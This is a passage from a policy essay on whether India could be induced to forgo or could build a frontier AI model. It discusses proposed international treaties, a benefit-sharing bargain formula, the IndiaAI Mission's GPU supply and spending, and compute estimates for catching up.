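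The usual reply is that buyers can spread their purchases among several suppliers and use open-weight models. Kumari reports that Aakrit Vaish, founder of the investment firm Activate, said restrictions on foreign models could push Indian startups towards open-source ones. Switching models is routine for a hospital that has its own tests for AI models and keeps its software separate from any particular one.

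The Emirates' experience shows a risk of relying on several suppliers, though. The country tried to use both American and Chinese technology until 2023, when the Biden administration put it under export restrictions because of its ties to Chinese companies. Joshi writes that it then cut back on Chinese technology, aligned its security standards with America's and became more reliant on Washington. It has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI since the start of 2024, so a lack of money hardly explains this reliance. India is a much larger market and would be harder to pressure, but it depends on American chips just as much.

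Open weights are a better answer because India keeps any model it has downloaded. But it will get a better model only if a foreign developer publishes one, so a government that relies on open weights has good reason to preserve the option of building its own.

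## The case that a good enough bargain could win India's restraint

India isn't building a frontier model now but could do so later. If the United States and China agree to limit frontier AI, they may one day want to protect that agreement by offering India something in return for not building one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next closest developer caught up.

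Finke (2026) has the same worry in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. In one scenario, a country that was far behind and has not signed the agreement buys enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and roughly catches up with the leaders. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and expects them to press everyone else to sign. India would feel that pressure, but the signatories would also value its signature.

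The hopeful case for a bargain is that India has no stated plan to match the leaders in AI, so it might give up little by promising not to, while the leaders might value that promise a great deal. If so, there should be a deal that benefits both sides. But researchers have proposed very different promises, and some would require India to give up far more than others.

### A treaty that bans large training runs

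Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Their team's draft treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors inside the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission.

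These limits would significantly restrict India's present programme. By the rough estimate used earlier, EKA-1 took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so India could not train another model like it. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model might be allowed, because it uses only 9 billion parameters per token and could train on up to about 18 trillion tokens before reaching the ceiling. BharatGen's planned trillion-parameter model would probably exceed it. If that model used 30 billion parameters per token and 15 trillion tokens (both invented figures), it would need 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

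Indian companies could keep running the open-weight models they already have and, within limits, adapt them. For a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token, adaptation on more than about 56 billion tokens would cross the 10²² line. An Indian company would then need a Chinese official's signature to improve a model's performance in Indian languages. It is hard to imagine an Indian government agreeing to that while its border with China is unsettled.

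Scher and colleagues would also limit how much India could improve its models through better methods. The compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, so a ceiling alone would soon stop working. Their draft restricts research that makes general-purpose models much better or much cheaper to train, and the design of more efficient AI chips. This could make the cheaper lines of research that Vembu favours illegal. The draft does encourage research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, which is closer to what Nilekani wants India to do.

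To verify this, members could keep clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips only in declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover far more than giant data centres. The rural health service in the previous section's example, with 42 GPUs, would have to run under international monitoring, which might involve resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. American and Chinese officials could also interview Indian researchers. Physical inspections might be lighter at military sites. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether states would accept the monitoring such an agreement needs, even if that monitoring worked.

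In return, members could keep buying and using AI chips. The draft treaty also mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as benefits, and pooled resources in a preparatory stage would spare countries the cost of fully independent programmes. Members of the governing council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the treaty's regular budget. But India can already buy chips and run models without promising anything, so the draft mainly offers to let it keep what it has.

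The draft is much more specific about the consequences of staying out. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members and could then cut off cloud services. They could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyber operations or military force against a country training dangerous models, whether or not it had signed. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. India appears in a footnote as one of the countries that acquired nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the draft gives it no particular role or reason to sign.

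### Safety rules in exchange for shared benefits

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a much milder arrangement, in which the United States and its democratic allies would form the core of a group. Most other states could join if they accepted three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits, and to keep dangerous systems away from non-members. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on American hopes for civilian nuclear technology.

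O'Keefe sets no compute threshold. Each member would apply common safety standards to frontier models within its borders, and models without dangerous capabilities would fall outside the agreement. An Indian company could therefore train a frontier model if it met those standards. India would give up some regulatory freedom, but it would not forgo frontier AI in any of the three grades set out earlier.

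He suggests offering cheaper access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and other local capacity-building, and cash. He thinks the recipient countries should take the lead in saying what they want. That is sensible, because a country with India's engineers would have little use for basic training but might care a lot about reserved computing capacity.

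Inspectors from a central organisation would check that members enforced their own rules, members would assess one another, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe does not mention India, but the third commitment could cause it trouble by requiring members to coordinate their export controls. Desai wants India to keep its own controls, partly so that it can go on dealing with Russia and Iran.

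Other proposals make access to chips or markets depend on certification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring countries without certified frontier regulation from importing advanced chips, while the United States and its allies might carry out frontier training runs in a joint project. India is not a US ally, so it would have to negotiate to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a system in which certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. India's software exporters sell heavily to the West, so a threat to that trade might influence Delhi more than an offer of free model access.

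The choice between these approaches matters more to India than the size of any payment. An Indian government could accept O'Keefe's rules and present them as ordinary safety regulation. It could not do this with the MIRI draft, because that draft would set a ceiling below one of India's own models and put Chinese inspectors in Indian data centres.

A higher ceiling might be easier to accept. Finke imagines one roughly equal to the compute that a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. Indian models use far less compute than that, so India could sign and change little of what it does now.

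### What other countries could offer

Research on benefit-sharing, or deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI across borders, gives a fuller list of what a bargain could offer. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the options into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, compares ways to share benefits but does not propose limits on AI development or a verification system. It names France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies are pursuing frontier AI, but not India. India would also care about protection and a share in decisions.

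Access is the easiest thing to offer and perhaps the least persuasive, because India already has so much of it. Dennis and colleagues point out that benefit-sharing may be redundant if markets would spread AI anyway. Indians can use the main American chatbots and download Chinese models, so a bargain based on ordinary access would offer India something it can already get free. Access to the best models on the same day and the same terms as American companies would be worth more, especially after the June directive. A licence to run a frontier model inside India would also be worth more, if the supplier could not later take the model back.

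India would want access to AI that can't be revoked, but the supplier would want to keep some control. O'Keefe warns that if sharing is badly designed, a country could take the chips and model weights, break its promise and keep everything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests giving other countries a frontier model on chips with built-in devices that enforce agreed rules. Those countries could use the model privately and nobody could withdraw it, but the devices would protect it from theft or misuse. India would still have to trust a foreign-made chip to work as its designers promised, which would be hard given its worries about kill switches.

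Hardware is a more lasting benefit than access, but a treaty could make it less so. The MIRI draft allows for chips that the governing council could turn off remotely if it could not verify compliance. An Indian data centre full of such chips would be more vulnerable to a foreign cut-off than India's existing data centres.

India's terms for buying chips have also improved without any Indian promise to forgo frontier AI, which leaves less for a later bargain to offer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American rule due to take effect in May 2025 put countries in three groups, with close allies almost free of restrictions, China and Russia barred, and most of the world in between. The Trump administration had already signalled that it would repeal the rule, and Pax Silica later brought the relief that Desai welcomes.

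India could be paid in cash, through a development fund or with shares in AI companies. Unlike cash, shares would rise in value if India's fear came true and the owners of frontier models took most of the profits. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal for AI companies to promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. But rivalry between the United States and China influences who gets the benefits of AI, so India could hardly count on a payment that depended on decades of goodwill.

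Protection could mean a security guarantee, but an agreement that stopped China from improving its frontier models would protect India even without one. Indian defenders would then face a fixed threat and could slowly catch up.

But they would have to believe that China had stopped. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would have to tell Washington and Beijing everything it learned, but other members would have no similar right, so India would depend largely on American assurances that China was complying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified pause between the two leaders in which the stock of chips keeps growing, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier in less time each year. The agreement holds only while each side still has time to respond to cheating, and India would have very few ways to respond without a programme of its own.

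A say in decisions might matter more to India than any of these. Desai warns against "mistaking access for autonomy" and wants India to help set the rules for AI and semiconductors. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a joint international project that would give otherwise uninvolved countries some influence over it and a share of its benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had earlier suggested a collaborative body that could give countries legitimate access to advanced systems. With such an arrangement, India could give up a national frontier programme and still take part in frontier work. Much would depend on whether Indian researchers passed the security checks and whether India had a vote that could block decisions.

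The MIRI draft offers less. The council could invite selected countries to its discussions, but its members could agree among themselves to amend the treaty, and the new terms would bind everyone. The draft leaves open which other countries might join the council, and its designers accept that states with large economies and armed forces will sign only if the treaty suits their interests. A permanent Indian seat with a veto would be a serious offer, but it would make the council slower, and other countries would ask for the same.

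### When India would accept

Whether India should take a deal depends on how much the deal improves on what India would have without it. Let A₁ be the value of the models and chips that India would get under the deal, and p₁ the chance that this access lasts. A₀ and p₀ are the same things without a deal. S is the added security and T any transfer of money. On the other side, q is now the chance that an Indian frontier programme succeeds, V the extra value of success and K the programme's cost. H is the value of keeping the option to build later, together with the standing that goes with it. India gains from accepting only if

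(p₁A₁ − p₀A₀) + S + T > max(0, qV − K) + H.

The subtraction on the left removes access that India could have had anyway. The "max" on the right counts a bad programme as zero, because India can decline to build a model that would lose money, but H remains even then. A share in decisions has no separate term, but it could raise p₁ by letting India block a cut-off and lower H by giving India standing in another form.

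Suppose, with invented numbers in the same units, that A₁ is 100, p₁ is 0.9, A₀ is 80 and p₀ is 0.8. Access is worth 90 under the deal and 64 without it, so the deal adds 26. If S is 5 and T is 10, the left side comes to 41. If q is 0.1, V is 200 and K is 30, a frontier programme would lose 10 on average, and India would not build one. The right side is therefore just H, so India accepts if H is 30 and refuses if it is 50.

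The table changes one or two of these invented numbers at a time.

| Case | Left side | If H = 30 | If H = 50 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 41 | Accepts | Refuses |
| Access under the deal is less reliable (p₁ = 0.7) | 21 | Refuses | Refuses |
| India gets better access without a deal (A₀ = 95) | 29 | Refuses | Refuses |
| India's present access becomes unreliable (p₀ = 0.5) | 65 | Accepts | Accepts |
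| Both kinds of access become unreliable (p₀ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.7) | 45 | Accepts | Refuses |

Reliability matters a great deal. India needs p₁ to be above 0.79 if H is 30 and above 0.99 if H is 50, and no foreign government could credibly promise that higher level. The United States could instead raise T from 10 to more than 19, but a large cash payment might make the deal look like a sale of sovereignty and so increase H too.

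The third row shows how generous access can make a binding promise harder to get. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, advises Washington to support useful AI applications abroad to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute". Such support may well persuade India not to build its own model, since a good rented model makes an Indian one less valuable. But it also raises A₀, so India has less to gain from signing anything. Generous access is therefore an easy way to keep India out of the race for now, but Washington may have to hold something back if it wants a binding promise.

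Withholding access can look much like a threat. In the fourth row, India accepts because its present access has become worse, although the deal has not improved. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing for coercion in this way. The last row shows why the tactic may work less well than hoped. If the government that undermines India's present access also guarantees its future access, India has good reason to place less value on both.

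Exit terms affect H. Finke recommends an agreement with a fixed first period, after which a new body would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. India would then give up its option for only a few years, so H should be lower than under the MIRI draft, where leaving means losing the chips. Finke chose four months because that is about how quickly a developer has built a frontier data centre. India would need far longer to build one, so the right to leave would be worth less to India than to the United States.

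### What the formula leaves out

The example assumes a deal offered in today's world. Once the United States, China and most other countries had signed a treaty like the MIRI draft, members would stop selling chips to India, so A₀, its access if it refused, would fall. That would push India towards signing. But V might rise, because an Indian frontier model would be worth more if everyone else had stopped. If V rose from 200 to 500 and the other numbers stayed the same, an Indian programme would be worth 20 and India would refuse even with H at 30. The signatories would have foreseen this, which is why the draft permits them to use force.

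Domestic politics could block a deal that passes the test. Cheaper AI would help millions of Indians a little, and few of them would notice. The losses would fall on researchers and companies such as Sarvam, who could organise against the deal, while opposition parties could accuse the government of accepting second-rank status. The 2005–2008 nuclear deal with the United States left India's weapons alone, but the government still had to survive a confidence vote over it. Ministers might therefore prefer a limit written into a chip contract to a treaty that parliament would debate, even if the treaty offered India more.

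India also has its own interest in avoiding an AI disaster, which none of the terms includes. Suppose a disaster would do India harm worth 10,000 in the same invented units, and India's signature would lower the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point. That adds 10 to the left side of the starting example, bringing it to 51, so India accepts even with H at 50. A government that took the danger as seriously as Scher and colleagues do would need to be offered very little.

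But if the United States and China had already stopped, India would get most of this benefit without signing, unless another country took their place. Its signature would matter only if India could plausibly build something dangerous. As long as Indian officials think the country is too far from the frontier to need a pause, foreign negotiators will struggle to persuade them that Indian restraint would make anyone safer, or to explain to their own taxpayers why it is worth paying for.

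## Could India build a frontier model?

India could not build a frontier model with the computers and teams it has now. The IndiaAI Mission lists enough chips to repeat a frontier training run of mid-2025 in about eleven months, but they are spread across several cities, belong to competing companies and are mostly idle. No Indian developer is known to have completed a run even a hundredth of that size. A few billion dollars would buy the missing hardware, if the United States allowed the sale. Experienced people would be harder to get, and the leading developers would have built better models by the time India finished.

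### How the IndiaAI Mission works

The Mission that the cabinet approved in March 2024 included a shared pool of at least 10,000 GPUs, to be built through public-private partnership, according to PMINDIA, the prime minister's website. Private companies buy the chips and bid to supply time on them. Fourteen have won contracts, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). After three rounds, the lowest bids averaged about ₹115 an hour, and about ₹140 for an Nvidia H100, which accounts for most of the chips in the first round. The state pays up to 40 per cent of the cost, which brings the average price to users down to the ₹65 an hour that Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026) advertises.

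A study by the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science, describes how researchers apply for the chips. Amazon's cloud business helped to fund the study. An established researcher who wants no subsidy can automatically get up to 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours, if they are available, which is enough to run 50 chips for about four days. A committee reviews requests for more computing time or chips, or for a subsidy, and considers the project's clarity, national importance and social value, as well as the team's experience.

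Model developers compete separately for government support. The government received more than 500 proposals and chose 12 teams in the first two phases, according to the Press Information Bureau. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government was backing 20 proposals by August 2026 and that the developers keep the intellectual property. Over 85 per cent of the computing subsidy has gone to building such models, according to the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre. The Mission therefore favours building models over applications, but it divides the money among many teams, and a frontier programme would have to give most of it to one or two.

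The government has also spent much less than it approved. Of the ₹10,371.92 crore outlay, it set aside ₹4,563 crore for computing, ₹1,971 crore for foundation models and ₹1,943 crore for start-up finance, according to Financial Express (2026). Takshashila's budget figures show that it spent ₹19.24 crore in 2024-25. It budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025-26, later cut to ₹800 crore, and ₹1,000 crore for 2026-27. Even if it spends the full ₹800 crore and ₹1,000 crore, it will have used only 18 per cent of the outlay after three of the five years.

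Takshashila also says that more than ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies has been "disbursed". That is more than the whole Mission had for its first two years, so the figure probably includes money the government has promised but not yet paid.

The explanation is partly a lack of ambition and partly the payment terms. The state mostly pays when somebody uses a chip, so an idle chip costs it little. In September 2025 computing suppliers and technology companies asked for the outlay to be doubled, but a senior official said the ministry was not considering it (Das and Aryan, 2025, *Push for more AI funds*). More money on the same terms might have gone unspent. In its latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of computing time in advance from the winning bidders and allocate it as users apply. That should raise spending even if use does not increase.

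### Onboarded, allocated and in use

Officials usually count "onboarded" GPUs, which suppliers have agreed to provide through the Mission's portal, though some are not yet running. In June 2025, when the government had approved 34,333 GPUs, suppliers had installed just over 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reported at the time that Jio and CtrlS, two of the ten suppliers in the first round, had not yet deployed any. An "allocated" GPU is one the Mission has assigned to a user, who may not be using it yet.

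| Date | GPUs | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 34,000 | Onboarded | Centre for Society and Policy |
| June 2025 | over 17,300 | Installed | Outlook Business |
| November 2025 | 22,754 | Allocated | Centre for Society and Policy |
| December 2025 | over 38,000 | Onboarded | Financial Express |
| June 2026 | over 45,000 | Onboarded | Financial Express |
| End of 2026 | 100,000 | Hoped for by Abhishek Singh | Financial Express |

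The latest official figure is thus a little over 45,000 GPUs onboarded, well short of the 58,000 that Vaishnaw led people to expect in February 2026, when he promised 20,000 more "in the coming weeks". Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026) gives a higher count of about 62,000, taken from Analytics India Magazine, but that count covers a broader group of chips connected with the Mission.

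Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported in March 2026 that only a fifth of the GPUs on the portal were in use. An October analysis by Rhodium Group, an American research firm, similarly found nearly 80 per cent unused, according to Financial Express. If a fifth of all 45,000 GPUs are in use, that is about 9,000.

Telecom Live blames slow installation, slow allocation and customers who are short of money. According to Outlook Respawn, founders have also complained of uncertain renewals and a seven-day limit on leases for some kinds of fine-tuning (adapting an existing model). Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* concludes that India is building computing capacity faster than it can use it. It adds that the big Indian software exporters deploy AI on global clouds and that few start-ups train models. A senior official told Business Standard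 in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell their spare capacity abroad.

Yet some developers cannot get GPUs when they need them. ZenteiQ trained the two small models it released in November on Google's own AI chips because it would have had to wait another three to four months for GPUs, its chief executive told Sharma in *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models*. Both accounts can be true, because a developer needs hundreds or thousands of linked chips at the same time and cannot use a few idle ones at each of several suppliers.

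### What Indian developers have trained

Sarvam and Soket AI, two start-ups in Bengaluru, set out to build models with 120 billion parameters (Das, 2025, *Sarvam likely to unveil India's maiden sovereign AI model by February*). Sarvam came close with its 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026. Soket's EKA-1 has 26.3 billion parameters, less than a quarter of what it planned. BharatGen has launched multilingual models but not yet its planned trillion-parameter one.

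The developers have put much more Indian material into their models than foreign companies do. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam told a panel in Bengaluru in November 2025 that existing models had less than 1 per cent Indian data. According to Das, Sarvam's model would have more than 17 trillion tokens, with 17 to 20 per cent of them, or about three trillion, from Indian data. At least 80 per cent was therefore to come from elsewhere, although Singh had said a month earlier that India's sovereign model would train entirely on Indian data (Deccan Herald, *AI Model India*, 2025).

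There is little independent evidence of how good these models are. The Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, claims that many Indian models launched in February "have been rated better across multiple parameters" than leading international systems, but it doesn't name the models, the tests or the testers. Rediff's *IndiaAI Mission Boosts National Autonomy With New Indigenous AI Models* (2026) and Sharma describe what EKA-1 is for, banking and cybersecurity in one account and mathematics and coding in the other, but neither gives any scores. Takshashila's view that the best models for reasoning are still American or Chinese is more believable.

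Training compute supports the same conclusion. The earlier estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for EKA-1 assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Soket describes EKA-1 as sparse, which normally means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the true figure is probably lower. If it uses fewer than about 22 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be below the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty. Sarvam's larger model uses 9 billion per token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

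### How far India's chips would go

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. It spends part of its time waiting for data and other chips, so a well-run project might get 40 per cent of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At this rate, training a dense EKA-1 would take a little over 800,000 GPU-hours.

By August 2026 the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh subsidised GPU-hours, or 9.3 million, for 237 projects. If all of them were on H100s, they would provide

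9.318 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

enough for about eleven models like EKA-1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is 37 times as much as all the sanctioned hours together, and Grok 4 is no longer a leading model.

The official total may be too low. The Centre for Society and Policy reports that the state had committed about ₹440 crore in computing subsidies by November 2025. Even if the state had paid the full ₹115 an hour, this would have bought 38 million hours, four times the figure given to parliament nine months later. The parliamentary figure may leave out the large allocations to model developers. The most generous assumption is that Takshashila's ₹1,100 crore covers 40 per cent of the price of every hour, which gives about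 240 million hours and 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even then, all the subsidised projects in India together would have used less compute than Grok 4.

The Mission's chips could do more than its users have asked of them. Suppose all 45,000 were H100s, belonged to one project and ran without interruption. They would perform 1.8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so a run the size of Grok 4's would take

5 × 10²⁶ / (1.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁷ seconds,

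or about 320 days. At the Mission's price of ₹140 an hour, it would cost about ₹4,900 crore, or roughly half a billion dollars. That is only slightly more than the Mission's five-year budget for computing. Foreign clouds charge about $4 an hour even for the A100, an older chip, according to the Centre for Society and Policy, and at that price the run would cost $1.4 billion. Either sum is affordable for a country of India's size. Vembu's estimate of more than $100 billion is for competing at the frontier, which takes many experiments and a new generation of chips every year or two.

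But the 320-day figure is only theoretical, because the real pool is mixed. Of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round, 12,896 were H100s and 1,480 were H200s, which are about as fast but have more memory. Others came from AMD. According to Inc42, one supplier's share included some L4s, which are far too weak for this work. The first round's H100s and H200s alone would need about 1,000 days.

The chips are also spread over six cities, as Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW* reports. In each training step, the chips calculate small corrections to the model's parameters from different pieces of text, and they must combine these corrections before starting the next step. For a dense model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, one set of corrections is 2 terabytes. A link between cities that carries 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds to send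 it. With 30 million tokens per step, the 45,000 chips would finish their calculations in 10 seconds and then spend most of their time waiting for the transfer. Engineers can make the exchanges smaller or less frequent, and large AI companies connect their own sites with much faster links, but India's competing suppliers have had no reason to build such links.

The GPU pool may be less scattered than the list of suppliers suggests. Sunil Gupta of Yotta claims that his company owns 60 to 70 per cent of India's GPU capacity and that most of the Indian models launched in February were trained in its facilities, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Vietnam Star. That would make it easier to assemble enough chips for a large training run, though Yotta's chips may not all be on the same fast network.

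A newer private cluster would be more suitable. The engineering group Larsen & Toubro is developing a campus in Chennai with 10,000 GPUs, including Nvidia B300s, according to Free Press Journal's *L&T Bags Large AI Order In Chennai* (2026). If all of them were B300s and each did two and a half times the work of an H100, they could complete a run like Grok 4's in about 580 days. But its owners are building the campus for commercial customers, so the government would have to buy or lease it.

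### People and private money

India has plenty of software engineers but very few people who have run a training project on tens of thousands of chips. It is the second-largest contributor to AI projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, according to Stanford figures that ministers often cite. Contributing code is useful practice, but a frontier team also has to know how to keep a months-long training run going when chips fail every day, and how to tell early that a costly run is going wrong.

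Many of the Indians who know how to build such a model work abroad. Eight people wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and two of them took their first degrees in India. American companies offer higher pay and enough chips to try an idea the same week. The Mission's ₹883 crore for skills goes mostly to university courses and introductory labs in smaller cities, which will not bring such people back. Start-up executives, researchers and cloud specialists told Business Standard that subsidised computing was unlikely to close India's capability gap on its own.

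Researchers who have emigrated can return, so emigration is easier to reverse than a lack of talent would be. Hiring 300 experienced researchers at $1 million a year each (both figures are invented) would cost India $300 million a year, less than the lower estimate for one training run. It would be harder to convince them that the project would have chips, independence and money for several years. India's AI programme had its budget cut by 60 per cent in its second year, which gives them reason to doubt that the funding would last.

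Private investors have not filled the gap. Indian AI start-ups raised $1.3 billion in 2025, about 0.6 per cent of global private equity and venture funding, according to Rhodium's figures in Financial Express. Sarvam raised $234 million in June 2026, including $150 million from HCLTech, an Indian software exporter. If Sarvam spent all $234 million on H100s at the Mission's lowest bid, it could pay for just under half of a training run like Grok 4's. Soket raised $27 million in a round led by the IndiaAI Mission, according to Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026). That would pay for about a twentieth of such a run, although Soket too aims eventually to build models with a trillion parameters. By comparison, Microsoft had spent more than $100 billion on its partnership with OpenAI by May 2026.

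Indian business has money for AI, but most of it goes into data centres. Investors have committed more than $100 billion to them, according to Mint's *The great compute buildout*. The government has also given a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign cloud companies that serve customers abroad from India. A data centre can earn steady rent from American customers, while an Indian frontier model would have to compete with them. Investors who choose data centres are probably right commercially, so the state would have to pay for most of a frontier programme.

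### Public supercomputers and Indian chips

The most powerful AI system at C-DAC, the government's advanced computing centre, is AIRAWAT. Together with an older machine, it reaches about 0.4 exaflops. It ranked 75th in the world in 2023, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. The government has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops for a state data centre in Delhi, and the Emirati company G42 plans the 8-exaflop machine described earlier.

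At a third of its rated speed, the G42 machine would need almost six years for a training run like Grok 4's, and the Delhi machine would need more than 40 at the same fraction of its own. But the G42 machine could repeat the training of a dense EKA-1 in about five days, and the Delhi machine could do it in under six weeks. The Delhi machine may be worth more than thousands of rented GPUs to a government that mainly wants to be sure it can train a modest model without asking a supplier.

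All of these systems still depend on foreign chips. Digital India, a government website, notes that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", evidently meaning Taiwan. In July 2026 the cabinet approved ₹1.27 lakh crore for Semicon 2.0, the second stage of India's semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is twelve times the outlay of the IndiaAI Mission. Krishnan had earlier called an Indian GPU one of the semiconductor programme's crucial goals. The government has approved 12 semiconductor projects, and three have begun commercial production.

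Designing a GPU would be easier for India than manufacturing one. India already has many chip designers, most of whom work for foreign companies, but none of its factories can make chips as advanced as the H100. A foreign factory would therefore have to make any such chip that India designed. India would no longer depend on Nvidia, but a foreign government could still stop the factory from filling the order. An Indian factory for such chips is unlikely to be ready in time for any frontier programme that starts this decade.

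### What a crash programme would need

If the government decided in 2027 to build a model that matched Grok 4 as quickly as possible, it would want perhaps 100,000 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips, in one place. These would finish the training run in about 145 days. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, the H100s would cost $3.1 billion, not including the buildings and networks. The programme would also need at least one large practice run and a few hundred experienced people.

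Electricity would not be the main obstacle. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its server and cooling, the site would need 150 megawatts. *Renewable energy demand could rise as data centres surge in India* (Usmani, 2026) reports that the first phase of the Chennai campus is designed for 250 megawatts and that India has another 1.3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction. Power would become a serious problem if India tried to keep up with the leaders. One of Usmani's sources, the founder of a renewable-energy company, estimates that supplying three-quarters of a one-gigawatt AI data centre's power from renewables would require investing about ₹40,000 crore in generation and storage, almost four times the IndiaAI Mission's outlay.

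The money exists too. A separate government research fund, which covers AI among other technologies, has a budget of ₹20,000 crore (about $2.1 billion) for 2026-27. However, the government budgeted the same amount the year before and then cut it to ₹3,000 crore, according to Takshashila. The government finds it harder to spend research money than to announce it, which would be a problem for a crash programme that had to spend quickly. The programme would also have to buy its chips while the United States still allowed the sale.

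India's nuclear and space programmes each had a central agency with its own laboratories and decades of protected funding. The IndiaAI Mission instead has suppliers, committees and 20 model proposals. To concentrate the work in one organisation, ministers would have to choose one company and disappoint others that they have been praising as national champions.

Even then, India's model would be years behind the leaders'. If the compute used in the leaders' largest training runs tripled each year after Grok 4 (an illustrative rate), a run in mid-2028 would take about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The same 100,000 chips would need more than ten years to complete it. India could probably build one impressive model, but matching the leaders year after year would take more spending than any Indian official has proposed.

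### Cheaper ways to catch up

Those who think India could build a frontier model more cheaply point out that the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls about threefold a year. At that rate, training a model as good as Grok 4 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026 and 1.9 × 10²⁵ in mid-2028. By late 2028, India could train such a model with the GPU-hours that the government had sanctioned by August 2026.

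DeepSeek is the favourite example of those who think India could build a frontier model. The company reported using only 2.8 million GPU-hours for the main training run of its V3 model, less than a third of the hours India has approved. The figure leaves out earlier experiments and salaries, but it still shows that a skilled group with a few thousand chips can come close to the frontier. India's shortage of such skilled groups is greater than its shortage of chips.

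Distillation can further reduce the computing power needed. A developer uses a strong model, the teacher, to answer a very large number of questions, then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. If the teacher uses 30 billion parameters per token and generates a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter, this takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Training a student with 9 billion active parameters on those tokens takes another 5.4 × 10²². Together, the two steps take about 80,000 GPU-hours at the rate used above, less than 1 per cent of the sanctioned total. Generating the answers is usually less efficient than training, but the GPU time needed would stay small even if it were ten times higher.

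The Indian developer Soket is already using EKA-1 to help train a much larger model for mathematics and code. A stronger foreign model could help more, but American companies usually forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Many open-weight models, including Chinese ones, have licences that allow it.

Better methods also help the leaders, who combine them with far more compute, and a student model rarely becomes much better overall than the teacher model it learns from. India could probably get within a year or so of the leaders this way for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, as long as foreign developers kept publishing good teacher models. If they stopped, an Indian team that had mostly learned to copy would have to make the next advance itself.

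## Can India rely on American supply?

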